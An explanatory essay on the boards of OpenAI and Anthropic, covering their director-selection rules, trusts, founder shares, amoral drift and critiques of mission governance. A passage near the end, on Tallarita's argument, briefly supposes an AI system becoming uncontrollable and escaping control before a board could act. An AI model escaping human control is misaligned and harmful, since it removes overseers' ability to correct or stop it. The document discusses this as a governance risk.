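# Whether corporate boards can protect the public interest in AI labs or become a means of control

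## What a board does and who chooses it at the leading AI labs

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it must approve the company's largest decisions, while the chief executive and other managers run the business day to day. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, whose job is largely to look after the shareholders' money.

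OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, each have a public mission in their legal documents, and each lets a body outside the ordinary shareholder vote choose some or all of its directors. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company. Both arrangements are meant to let someone at the top refuse a step that is profitable but dangerous.

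People disagree about whether these boards can protect the public interest or might instead leave a few insiders in control while claiming to serve the public. The dispute has become more pressing as the companies turn to the stock market for money. Anthropic closed its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidential paperwork for its own IPO, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

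### The work and duties of directors

The board of a young technology company usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-term choices such as whether to sell the company, according to the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Investors commonly ask for board seats in return for their money, and together they often hold most of the votes. Such a board answers directly to investors, since directors who disappoint them can lose their seats.

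Most directors have other jobs. They meet a limited number of times a year, and much of what they know about the company comes from the managers they supervise. They therefore influence the company through a few formal decisions, above all the choice of chief executive. Boards also delegate some work to committees. For example, a nominating committee proposes or vets board candidates, and a safety committee reviews hazards.

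Every director has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. The duty is the same no matter who chose the director, so a director chosen by an investor or a trust cannot simply follow its instructions.

Courts rarely second-guess directors who meet these standards. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision was good for the company. A plaintiff must overcome that presumption, for instance by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence. The rule protects directors whether they delay a product for safety reasons or release it despite safety concerns.

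### The legal forms

Suppose a board must decide whether to release an AI model that would earn a billion dollars in its first year but that testers think might help someone build a weapon. The reasons the directors are allowed to act on depend on the kind of organization they serve.

In an ordinary corporation, directors can hold back a model if they can connect the decision to the company's long-run interests. This is often easy, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. It is much harder if the directors expect shareholders to lose and only outsiders to gain.

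A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can step in when the directors stray from it. A nonprofit board could give up the billion dollars without needing a business reason. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise money by offering investors part of its profits.

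A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests does not rank them. Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, told Time that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate." The directors in the example could therefore hold the model back for the sake of strangers, or release it after weighing the danger.

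Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must use the property they hold to advance an aim, rather than look after it for named people, such as the children of someone who has died, as in a more familiar kind of trust. That property is a special share that lets the trustees elect directors.

Companies can also issue dual-class stock, whose classes carry unequal votes, so that a small group, usually the founders, can sell most of a company and keep most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have fought the practice for years. Ritter also found that dual-class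 technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it.

### Why the founders left the ordinary form

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. They wanted to be free to make decisions that would cost investors money, such as withholding an unsafe system, and they expected a company under pressure for returns to handle such decisions badly. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

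Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed investors nothing. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Both the board's control and the cap reflected the founders' worry about profit.

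On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC and gave all the subsidiary's owners ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. Several of the powers described below come from the restructuring agreements, the conditions OpenAI accepted from the two attorneys general.

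Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety and started Anthropic in 2021. They made it a PBC and took investors' money, but they thought the PBC form was not enough. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 and, in explaining it, pointed out that all the main ways corporate law holds directors to account push them towards stockholders' financial interests. Although a PBC's directors may consider the public's interests, the public cannot vote them out.

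The second half of Anthropic's argument is about externalities, the harms or benefits of a deal for people who never agreed to it. Pollution is the standard example, and Anthropic added the risks that banks pose to the whole financial system and weapons to national security. If a lab sells a dangerous model, the lab and its customer share the gains, but much of the harm may fall on other people. Shareholders do not bear that harm, so directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to consider it. Anthropic's remedy was to let people with no financial stake in the company choose part of the board.

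The argument is sound, but it does not by itself justify a special board. The usual remedies for externalities are regulation, taxes and liability, which work regardless of who the directors are. A mission board is most useful where the law does not yet adequately address the danger, as was broadly true of AI in 2023.

### Who chooses the directors at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time, because it alone holds a special class of stock, Class N. Those directors appoint the chief executive. The Foundation is a nonprofit without shareholders, so its own board's sitting directors choose new members.

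Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original conversion plan, interprets the Foundation's rights slightly differently. It says that only the Foundation can hire PBC directors, but that the Foundation's right to fire them is "non-exclusive", so another party can remove them too. This is a limited concern because only the Foundation could name a replacement.

None of this depends on how much of the company the Foundation owns. When the conversion closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the body that controls OpenAI therefore has a very large financial interest in its company's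 success.

More awkwardly, the two boards have mostly the same members. When OpenAI announced the structure, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the PBC's board, which the company said would avoid "fragmented governance." A second Foundation director was to be off the PBC's board within a year. Two newcomers, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, also joined both boards at once. If the Foundation wanted to remove the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, most of its own directors would be voting on their own removal.

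The exceptions to the overlap are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026. Both sit on the PBC's board only as non-voting observers. The OpenAI Foundation says the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit business.

According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The SSC can then require changes, and under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general it can stop the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

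The SSC's power over releases is the most specific safety power that any board committee at OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have. The descriptions are a little vague about whether a release needs the SSC's agreement beforehand or goes ahead unless the SSC objects. The power is weaker if the SSC has to object, because it must then notice a problem in time and be willing to fight over it, whereas a requirement for prior agreement would leave managers to persuade the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the power "an effective approval right", which is closer to requiring prior agreement, but says the committee only "supposedly" has it.

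The duties that come with this power are unusually strict. According to Not For Private Gain, the SSC owes its duty to the mission alone. The PBC's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. The ordinary PBC balancing does not apply to those questions, so the directors in the earlier example could not cite the billion dollars as a reason to release the model.

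### Who chooses the directors at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust elects four directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, according to the company's final prospectus as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The Trust's power to elect directors comes from a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing and carries no vote on other shareholder business. Anthropic first described the design on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Under that plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They have had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

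A majority of the sitting trustees also appoints each new trustee, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. One of the five seats was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. When it announced a new trustee that summer, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity.

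In practice, Anthropic's seven founders choose the other three directors. Through a company they own together, they hold one share of Class F stock, the founder share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares, including the public, split the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg reports that the filing warned buyers they will generally not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote."

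This works only if a majority of the founders agree. Otherwise, their company must cast the founder share in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders decide. While all seven founders remain in place, any four who agree can fill three board seats. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their actual voting power is somewhat above 50.1%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that would not reduce the votes attached to the founder share.

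Large investors have little say by comparison. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares the underwriters could buy. Their Class N shares carry the same right to profits as Class A shares but no general vote. (At OpenAI, Class N stock carries the power to appoint directors.) Amazon and Google both do extensive business with Anthropic, and any influence they have would have to come from their contracts with it.

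Investors had more formal say before the IPO. Under the charter then in force, common shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock, who were investors, elected one, and the Trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The founders now dominate the vote for all three seats outside the Trust's control.

#### The seat that employees can decide

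Zinner says only that one of the Trust's four seats needs an additional approval. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, gives more detail. When the trustees fill this "designated" seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the question to Anthropic's employees for a vote. The company has created another class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders. It pays nothing and carries votes only on certain limited matters, and employees would presumably use it to vote on the designated seat.

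The condition matters because, without the designated seat, the Trust can count on three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the founders. When the board is divided, the Trust's majority may therefore depend on a director acceptable to the nominating committee and the staff.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects the people who nominate directors to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, written by Reuters reporters, says that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. Anthropic used this exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power over the board is therefore the legal reason an executive can help contest one of the Trust's choices.

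The trustees still have some power. They fill three seats without the committee's approval, and a contested fourth choice goes to several thousand employees, whose views no one can be sure of in advance. It is also reasonable to involve employees, who know the company well and whose cooperation any new board would need. But the usual description, "the Trust elects a majority of the board", leaves out a condition that would matter most in a serious dispute.

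#### What the Trust can do with its seats

If the trustees lost confidence in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace some of them, and four of the seven directors would then have to vote him out. Any new directors would also owe their duties to the company and would have to decide for themselves whether to dismiss him. If the board did dismiss him, he would remain a director for as long as the founders wanted, because the Trust does not control his seat.

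The trustees temporarily gave up their board majority by leaving one of the Trust's four seats unfilled. In October 2026, the vacancy left three directors from each side. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

According to the draft prospectus, the Trust can elect and remove directors but has no vote on general shareholder business. Some reports describe broader powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. The pre-IPO charter did give the Trust a right to advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Most likely, the trustees hear of such a step early but can stop it only through the directors they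 elect.

No one at Anthropic has a publicly documented power like the SSC's. Its board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, but the prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board. A board can always take up a question it thinks important enough, but a committee with a written power to halt a release does not first have to establish that the question falls within its authority.

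The two special shares last for different periods. The founder share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company, and the founders may end it ten years after the IPO. Once it ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider buying up shares could not replace all the directors at once. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but a large enough majority of shareholder votes can end the Trust without the trustees' consent, under a provision called the failsafe.

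### How other AI developers compare

Three other large American AI developers have more conventional boards: Meta, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Shareholders elect the whole board at each company, and founders hold most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. These founders are Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Elon Musk at SpaceX.

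| Company | Who elects the board | Who holds most shareholder votes | Does any director have a public duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation, on the choice of directors | Yes: to balance the public benefit with shareholders' money, and to leave that money out of safety decisions |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven, one of them subject to a possible employee vote; shareholders elect three | The seven founders, with 50.1% when most of them agree | Yes: to balance the public benefit with shareholders' money |
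| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Alphabet | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | No |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Shareholders | Elon Musk | No |

"No" in the last column means that the directors have only the ordinary duties. They must still obey the law, and they can protect the public where this also serves the company, but they have no mission that they must weigh against profit. Alphabet's charter gives the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity" that Delaware permits a corporation, the standard wording.

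xAI used to belong in different company. Fan and Nguyen counted it in 2025, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, among the AI startups that had adopted unusual structures out of concern for safety. Under SpaceX, its ultimate board is an ordinary one.

Founder control is normal in this industry, and Anthropic's version is milder than Meta's. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's entire board with his own votes, while Anthropic's founders can fill three of seven seats. OpenAI's formal rules go furthest in taking the choice of directors away from shareholders, but largely the same people sit on its supervising board and the board it supervises.

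### Four views of these boards

People who have looked hard at these arrangements disagree about what they are good for.

- Some critics think the boards are too weak, because a chief executive who has the staff and the investors behind him can defeat directors whose authority exists mainly on paper.
- Others fear that the structures are a way of taking control, in which a public mission attracts money, talent and trust, and a few people then use or change the rules for their own ends.
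- Defenders reply that even an imperfect mission board gives the public, employees and others whom AI affects a better hearing than an ordinary company would.
- The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper Fortune (2026) reported, see the danger in too much independence: mission guardians, people who can override investors and whom investors do not choose, may do a company serious damage.

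## The case that boards are too weak to hold a lab to its mission

Critics who think mission boards are weak often begin with amoral drift, the tendency of a company to shed its social commitments under market pressure. The economists Hart and Zingales named the idea and worked out a mechanism for it in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). The mechanism does not depend on greedy shareholders, and a company can drift even when most of its owners would vote to stop it.

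### How a company drifts

Hart and Zingales were answering Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the rules and leave good works to individuals. His argument makes sense for charity, since shareholders can give away their own dividends. It fails when the same act produces both the profit and the harm, and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. In one of their examples, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and a shareholder worried about mass killings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control. Releasing a dangerous AI model would be a similar case.

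In Hart and Zingales's model, a founder sells a company to many small shareholders. A new board must choose between a clean way of doing business and a dirty one, which earns more but harms outsiders. The shareholders care somewhat about the harm, but only when they feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales use this assumption to explain why people with a conscience own shares in tobacco and gun companies.

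In an example with invented numbers, a share in the clean company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money sees that the share would be worth $120 if the company turned dirty, and offers $110 to anyone who will sell. The bidder also says that once it has more than half of the shares, it will force out the remaining holders at $104. Each holder would count the social harm as a loss of $30 a share if they were responsible for it.

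1. A single owner of the whole company would refuse. Selling brings $110 minus $30 of harm, or $80 a share, and keeping the company is worth $100.
2. With thousands of owners, each has almost no chance of deciding the outcome. At one chance in 10,000, the $30 shrinks to less than a cent.
3. A holder who expects the bid to fail should still sell, because the bidder pays $110 regardless and the holder can buy back in at $100.
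4. A holder who expects the bid to succeed should also sell, because $110 is better than $104.
5. Everyone sells, and the company turns dirty.

The harm would outweigh even the $6 difference in the fourth step only if a shareholder had at least a one-in-five chance of being decisive. But the same shareholders would choose differently in a vote on the policy itself. A vote matters only if it is decisive, so a conscientious shareholder votes as if it will be and counts the full $30 of harm. That makes the dirty share worth $90 to them, so they prefer the clean one at $100.

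The directors can anticipate this. While they keep the company clean, its shares trade at $100, and a bidder can profit by buying it and replacing the directors. If they turn it dirty themselves, the price rises to $120 and a bidder has nothing to gain, so the harm happens without a takeover.

No comparable pressure pushes companies the other way. An idealist who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $120 for shares that would be worth $100 after the cleanup, and each idealist would prefer that someone else take the loss.

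Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how little room directors may have to refuse a high offer. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing would have breached their fiduciary duties because his price was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation's charter is supposed to let directors refuse such an offer.

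### How much of the takeover threat remains

Hart and Zingales say the takeover threat is weaker than it used to be. Delaware's courts have made it very hard for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below its offer. Many companies can also use a poison pill, which issues large amounts of cheap stock if a bidder's stake grows too large. In practice, the bidder must then first win a shareholder vote, where shareholders' moral concerns can again affect the outcome.

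In *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, Bond and Levit (2026) tested the takeover step in a formal model where shareholders who refuse to sell keep their shares. In the example above, a holder who refused would end up with a share worth $120 instead of $110 in cash. This temptation to hold out offsets the small holder's lack of responsibility, so harmful bids succeed less easily than Hart and Zingales suggested.

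But shareholders' moral concerns can also help the bidder. Shareholders will sell if they would rather give up the $10 gain than own part of a dirty company. Bond and Levit think this may explain why Philip Morris International, the tobacco company, was able to buy Vectura, a maker of inhaled medicines for lung disease, for £1.1 billion in 2021. Thirty-five health organizations warned against the sale, but shareholders approved it with 75% support, including from many funds whose mandates nominally excluded tobacco.

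A hostile bidder is unlikely to take over OpenAI or Anthropic, because buying shares would not give it control of the board. The two companies have adopted several of the defenses that Hart and Zingales list for a founder who wants to keep a company clean, such as stock with unequal voting rights, a mission in the charter and a board that picks its own successors.

Hart and Zingales also doubted these defenses. Judges already defer to directors on ordinary business decisions, so a shareholder would find it even harder to win a lawsuit over a loosely worded mission. They therefore questioned whether benefit corporations would succeed. They thought that self-selecting boards worked well at charities, where most decisions are a matter of taste, but that in a business they also protect incompetent managers.

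They said drift might also continue without bidders because many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price. The PBC form should at least correct that mistake, but it does not make directors use their freedom. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that a benefit corporation can treat the public as a pretext while pursuing profit. They predicted that PBC status would be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI, but they were reacting to reports that the company would drop nonprofit control altogether, which it did not do.

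### Why superstakeholders have more leverage than shareholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, accepts that the labs have weakened their shareholders but argues that shareholders were never the main threat. It points instead to superstakeholders, the employee groups and suppliers that hold equity and also provide something essential to the company.

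A shareholder's power comes from the company's own rules, which determine when shareholders vote and on what, and can create a class of stock with no vote at all. If a disappointed shareholder sells, someone else owns the share and the company keeps running. But if the engineers who train the models leave, the work stops, and no charter can make them stay. A computing supplier may be bound by a contract, but it can refuse to extend it or to provide more capacity when the company needs it.

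Equity affects how these people want to use their leverage. An employee on a plain salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, mostly wants the company to survive and gains little if a risky bet pays off. A large block of stock makes the bet attractive. To use invented numbers again, an employee might earn $400,000 a year and hold $4 million in stock. If holding back a model cuts the share price by 10%, that employee loses the equivalent of a year's pay. Workers in most industries also have reason to fear a single-minded pursuit of profit, which may lower their wages or eliminate their jobs. Skilled AI developers are in such demand that this fear hardly restrains them.

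The chapter's main evidence is that OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which promised jobs to all of them. They had a lot of money at stake, since a share sale completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft was an investor and also supplied OpenAI's servers, and Altman had once said that losing those servers would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed."

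This fits the theory, but it does not prove that money motivated the staff. The chapter offers its account as speculation, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. Employees may simply have thought that the board had made a bad decision and explained it badly. But for the claim that boards are weak, the employees' motive matters less than their success. The directors had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but they could not enforce their choice against people they could not replace.

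Engineers could also use this leverage for safety. If they refused to work on a dangerous model, they might stop it sooner than a committee could. At Anthropic's market debut, Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start," according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the staff share that obsession, it may protect the public better than the Trust does. But that protection depends on whom the company hires and what they continue to believe, and trustees can't guarantee either.

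#### Suppliers and staff at Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their stock carries no general vote. According to the superstakeholder argument, this makes little difference because Anthropic also depends on its large investors for computing and finance. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion more stock at the time of the IPO, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Such arrangements are part of what the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) calls circular financing, in which money moves among companies that are one another's investors, lenders and customers.

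*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of that size would make it harder for the board to hold back a major model, because the company would lose the model's revenue while still having to pay for the computing.

The Harvard chapter assumed that labs pay people in stock because startups have little cash and banks will not lend to them. That premise is weaker now that Anthropic has, by Mowshowitz's count, $131 billion on hand as of October 2026 and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. It could pay more of its staff and suppliers in cash. But the two sums together cover less than a third of the computing commitments, and employees who already own stock will still care about its price. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees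 together can overrule the Trust, which gives employees some formal power.

### Paying people to care about safety

If equity gives superstakeholders the wrong incentives, a lab could try changing the equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests performance share units, a common form of pay in which the number of shares an employee receives depends on results, usually over three years. Employees would get more shares if the lab met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not. Other companies have tied executives' pay to targets such as lower carbon emissions.

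The chapter then gives good reasons to doubt its own proposal. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay. That is normally the board, which may itself have drifted from the mission. The chapter favors an outside assessor resembling Anthropic's Trust instead. It also cites research finding that companies set the social and environmental targets in executive pay so that executives nearly always reach them.

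Another difficulty is that a researcher may receive the shares after three years, while a flaw in the research may not come to light for ten. A lab could delay the shares longer, but then recruits would go elsewhere. This objection is weaker if the danger is close. Anthropic's core business plan, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, is to have AI improve itself. That might well cause serious trouble within three years.

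The chapter's other idea is to raise money through debt that punishes drift, and to use the cash to pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise want stock. It describes two instruments that legal scholars have proposed:

- A corporate social responsibility bond is a loan that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. If a lab borrowed $1 billion this way and then neglected safety, its shareholders would be $1 billion poorer.
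- Flexible low-yield paper, or FLY paper, is a cheap loan that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's share of the company.

Both would give profit-minded owners a reason to leave the mission alone. But lenders would be hard to find, because someone who buys the bond gets the money back only if the lab fails at its mission. The purchase is therefore close to a donation, and donations had already proved too small for OpenAI. According to the chapter, this is partly because startups cannot sell securities to the general public, which includes many investors with social concerns. Anthropic now can, but it would still need an extraordinary number of generous lenders to make a difference to commitments of $800 billion, and someone would have to judge whether the company had abandoned its mission.

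### Directors who are part-time and badly informed

Part-time directors can lose touch with the company they supervise. In early 2024 Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's nonprofit board while also running the company Sierra, described the role as "governance" rather than "day-to-day operations." Most directors would describe their job the same way. The Harvard chapter suggests that this distance may have kept the 2023 board from anticipating how the staff and Microsoft would respond to Altman's removal.

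Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the company's managers, because they choose directors who supervise those managers. The chapter cites studies finding that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. It argues that trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to feel that way, and notes that two of the first five had left and not been replaced when it was written. But the terms are renewable, so a trustee could serve for many years and come to know the company well.

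Even if directors attended more meetings, they would still rely on managers for information. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A board that doubts its chief executive's account has few other sources of information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in a similar position because it reviews models after the company's own staff have assessed them. A committee can ask for more tests, but it must first suspect that something is missing.

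### Rivals who will not wait

Even if a board has good information, a loyal staff and the nerve to hold back a profitable model, a competitor may release a similar one a few weeks later. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if their peers don't slow down, because a catastrophe would harm everyone no matter which company caused it. They also expect ordinary companies to attract more investment and to lure away engineers, including some who worry about AI but want to work on the most advanced systems. A mission-driven lab can compete by becoming more like its rivals, but that defeats the purpose of its structure.

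Economic theory only partly supports this view. Hart and Zingales found that intense competition can make shareholders more willing to choose the clean option. When many companies have driven prices down, the dirty option earns little, so shareholders lose less by giving it up. But Hart and Zingales also found that when only two companies sell the same product, a clean company with higher costs loses the whole market to its dirty rival, and the harm happens anyway. Frontier AI, with a handful of large developers, looks more like the two-company case, although a lab with a distinctive product would not lose all its customers over a short delay.

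Anthropic's prospectus reflects this pressure. As Mowshowitz read it in October 2026, the company would voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside it, but wanted any broader slowing of AI development to apply across the industry. The company also said its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve self-improving AI. A director who believed this could in good conscience vote to continue development, because a safety-minded lab has to stay at the frontier to have any influence there. That argument may be right, but a board that accepts it will find a reason to continue in almost every case.

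### Tallarita on catastrophic risk

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, concluded from the Altman episode that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk from AI. In a Harvard Business Review article, which Board Agenda reported in December 2023, he argued that if a system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thought good governance could help during a transition, but that governments would have to take over the task.

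A company that is serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives, but Tallarita knew of no corporate structure that had reliably prevented amoral drift. Making directors independent is not enough, because directors with nothing to gain from profit may also have little reason to work hard for the mission. Tallarita suggested tying directors' incentives to social goals and having outsiders scrutinize their decisions, but thought the best hope was to make safety profitable, so that the profit motive would help the board.

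Tallarita also wanted boards to have more "cognitive distance", the difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. The board that fired Altman had many AI experts and may have had too little distance. The business people who replaced them might also have too little. This advice is hard to follow because the outsiders who bring the most distance also depend most on managers to explain the technology. Tallarita's answer was to reward directors for putting in time and arguing openly.

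After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Tallarita returned to the subject with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare. They discussed the company's disinterested trustees, its classes of stock, and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. By the standards Tallarita set out in 2023, Anthropic constrains its investors much better than its executives, since the founders who can fill three board seats include the chief executive. The trustees own no shares, which makes them more independent but does not give them a reason to be vigilant.

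Tallarita's point about pulling the plug too late is strongest for a system that has already escaped control. It is weaker for earlier decisions, such as whether to train or release a model, when a board can still prevent the danger. But holding back at that stage means accepting a definite loss of revenue to avoid an uncertain danger. As Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay, the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

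McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a further danger in relying on these boards before they have passed such a test. An unusual structure may reassure regulators, who then supervise the labs too loosely. A weak mission board could therefore leave the public worse off than an ordinary board, which wouldn't give regulators that reassurance.

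## The case that board structures become a means of taking control

An unusual board may reassure donors, employees and politicians as well as regulators. They may give a lab more support than they would give an ordinary company because they expect someone other than its managers and investors to have the final say. Some critics fear that insiders can gain this support and then keep control for themselves.

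A rug pull means gaining money, staff or trust on the promise of one set of rules, then changing or using the rules to take control. The term comes from cryptocurrency fraud, in which promoters talk up a new coin and disappear with the buyers' money. Applied to an AI lab, the argument has four steps:

1. A lab promises that people who serve the public will control it.
2. The promise brings in donations, staff, political goodwill and lighter scrutiny.
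3. The few people who hold the board seats, or the power to amend the rules, change the terms or use them for their own ends.
4. By then, outsiders cannot take back what they gave.

Directors who can choose their own successors, or a few people with enough votes to amend the charter, can take control of an AI lab without breaking any law or rule.

### What the labs promised and received

Promises to do good are common, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose parent company has an ordinary board. OpenAI and Anthropic also made a more specific promise about who would be in charge. OpenAI put a charity in control, and Anthropic announced in 2023 that five people with no financial stake would eventually choose most of its directors.

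OpenAI's nonprofit promise brought in money and people. Donors gave the nonprofit its first funds, and it received tax benefits as a charity. Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists who named amoral drift, argued that letting such an organization abandon its purpose would allow companies to exploit tax law unfairly and betray their donors, according to ProMarket (2025), where he is faculty director. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that twelve former employees have said the promise was also a key part of how OpenAI recruited.

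The evidence that mission boards bring lighter scrutiny is weaker. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the commitment as leaving audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority receiving reports or imposing penalties. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as building a national system of self-government. Boards matter more when a government relies on them this way. But Görgen does not connect the commitment to the unusual boards at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration may have preferred self-regulation anyway.

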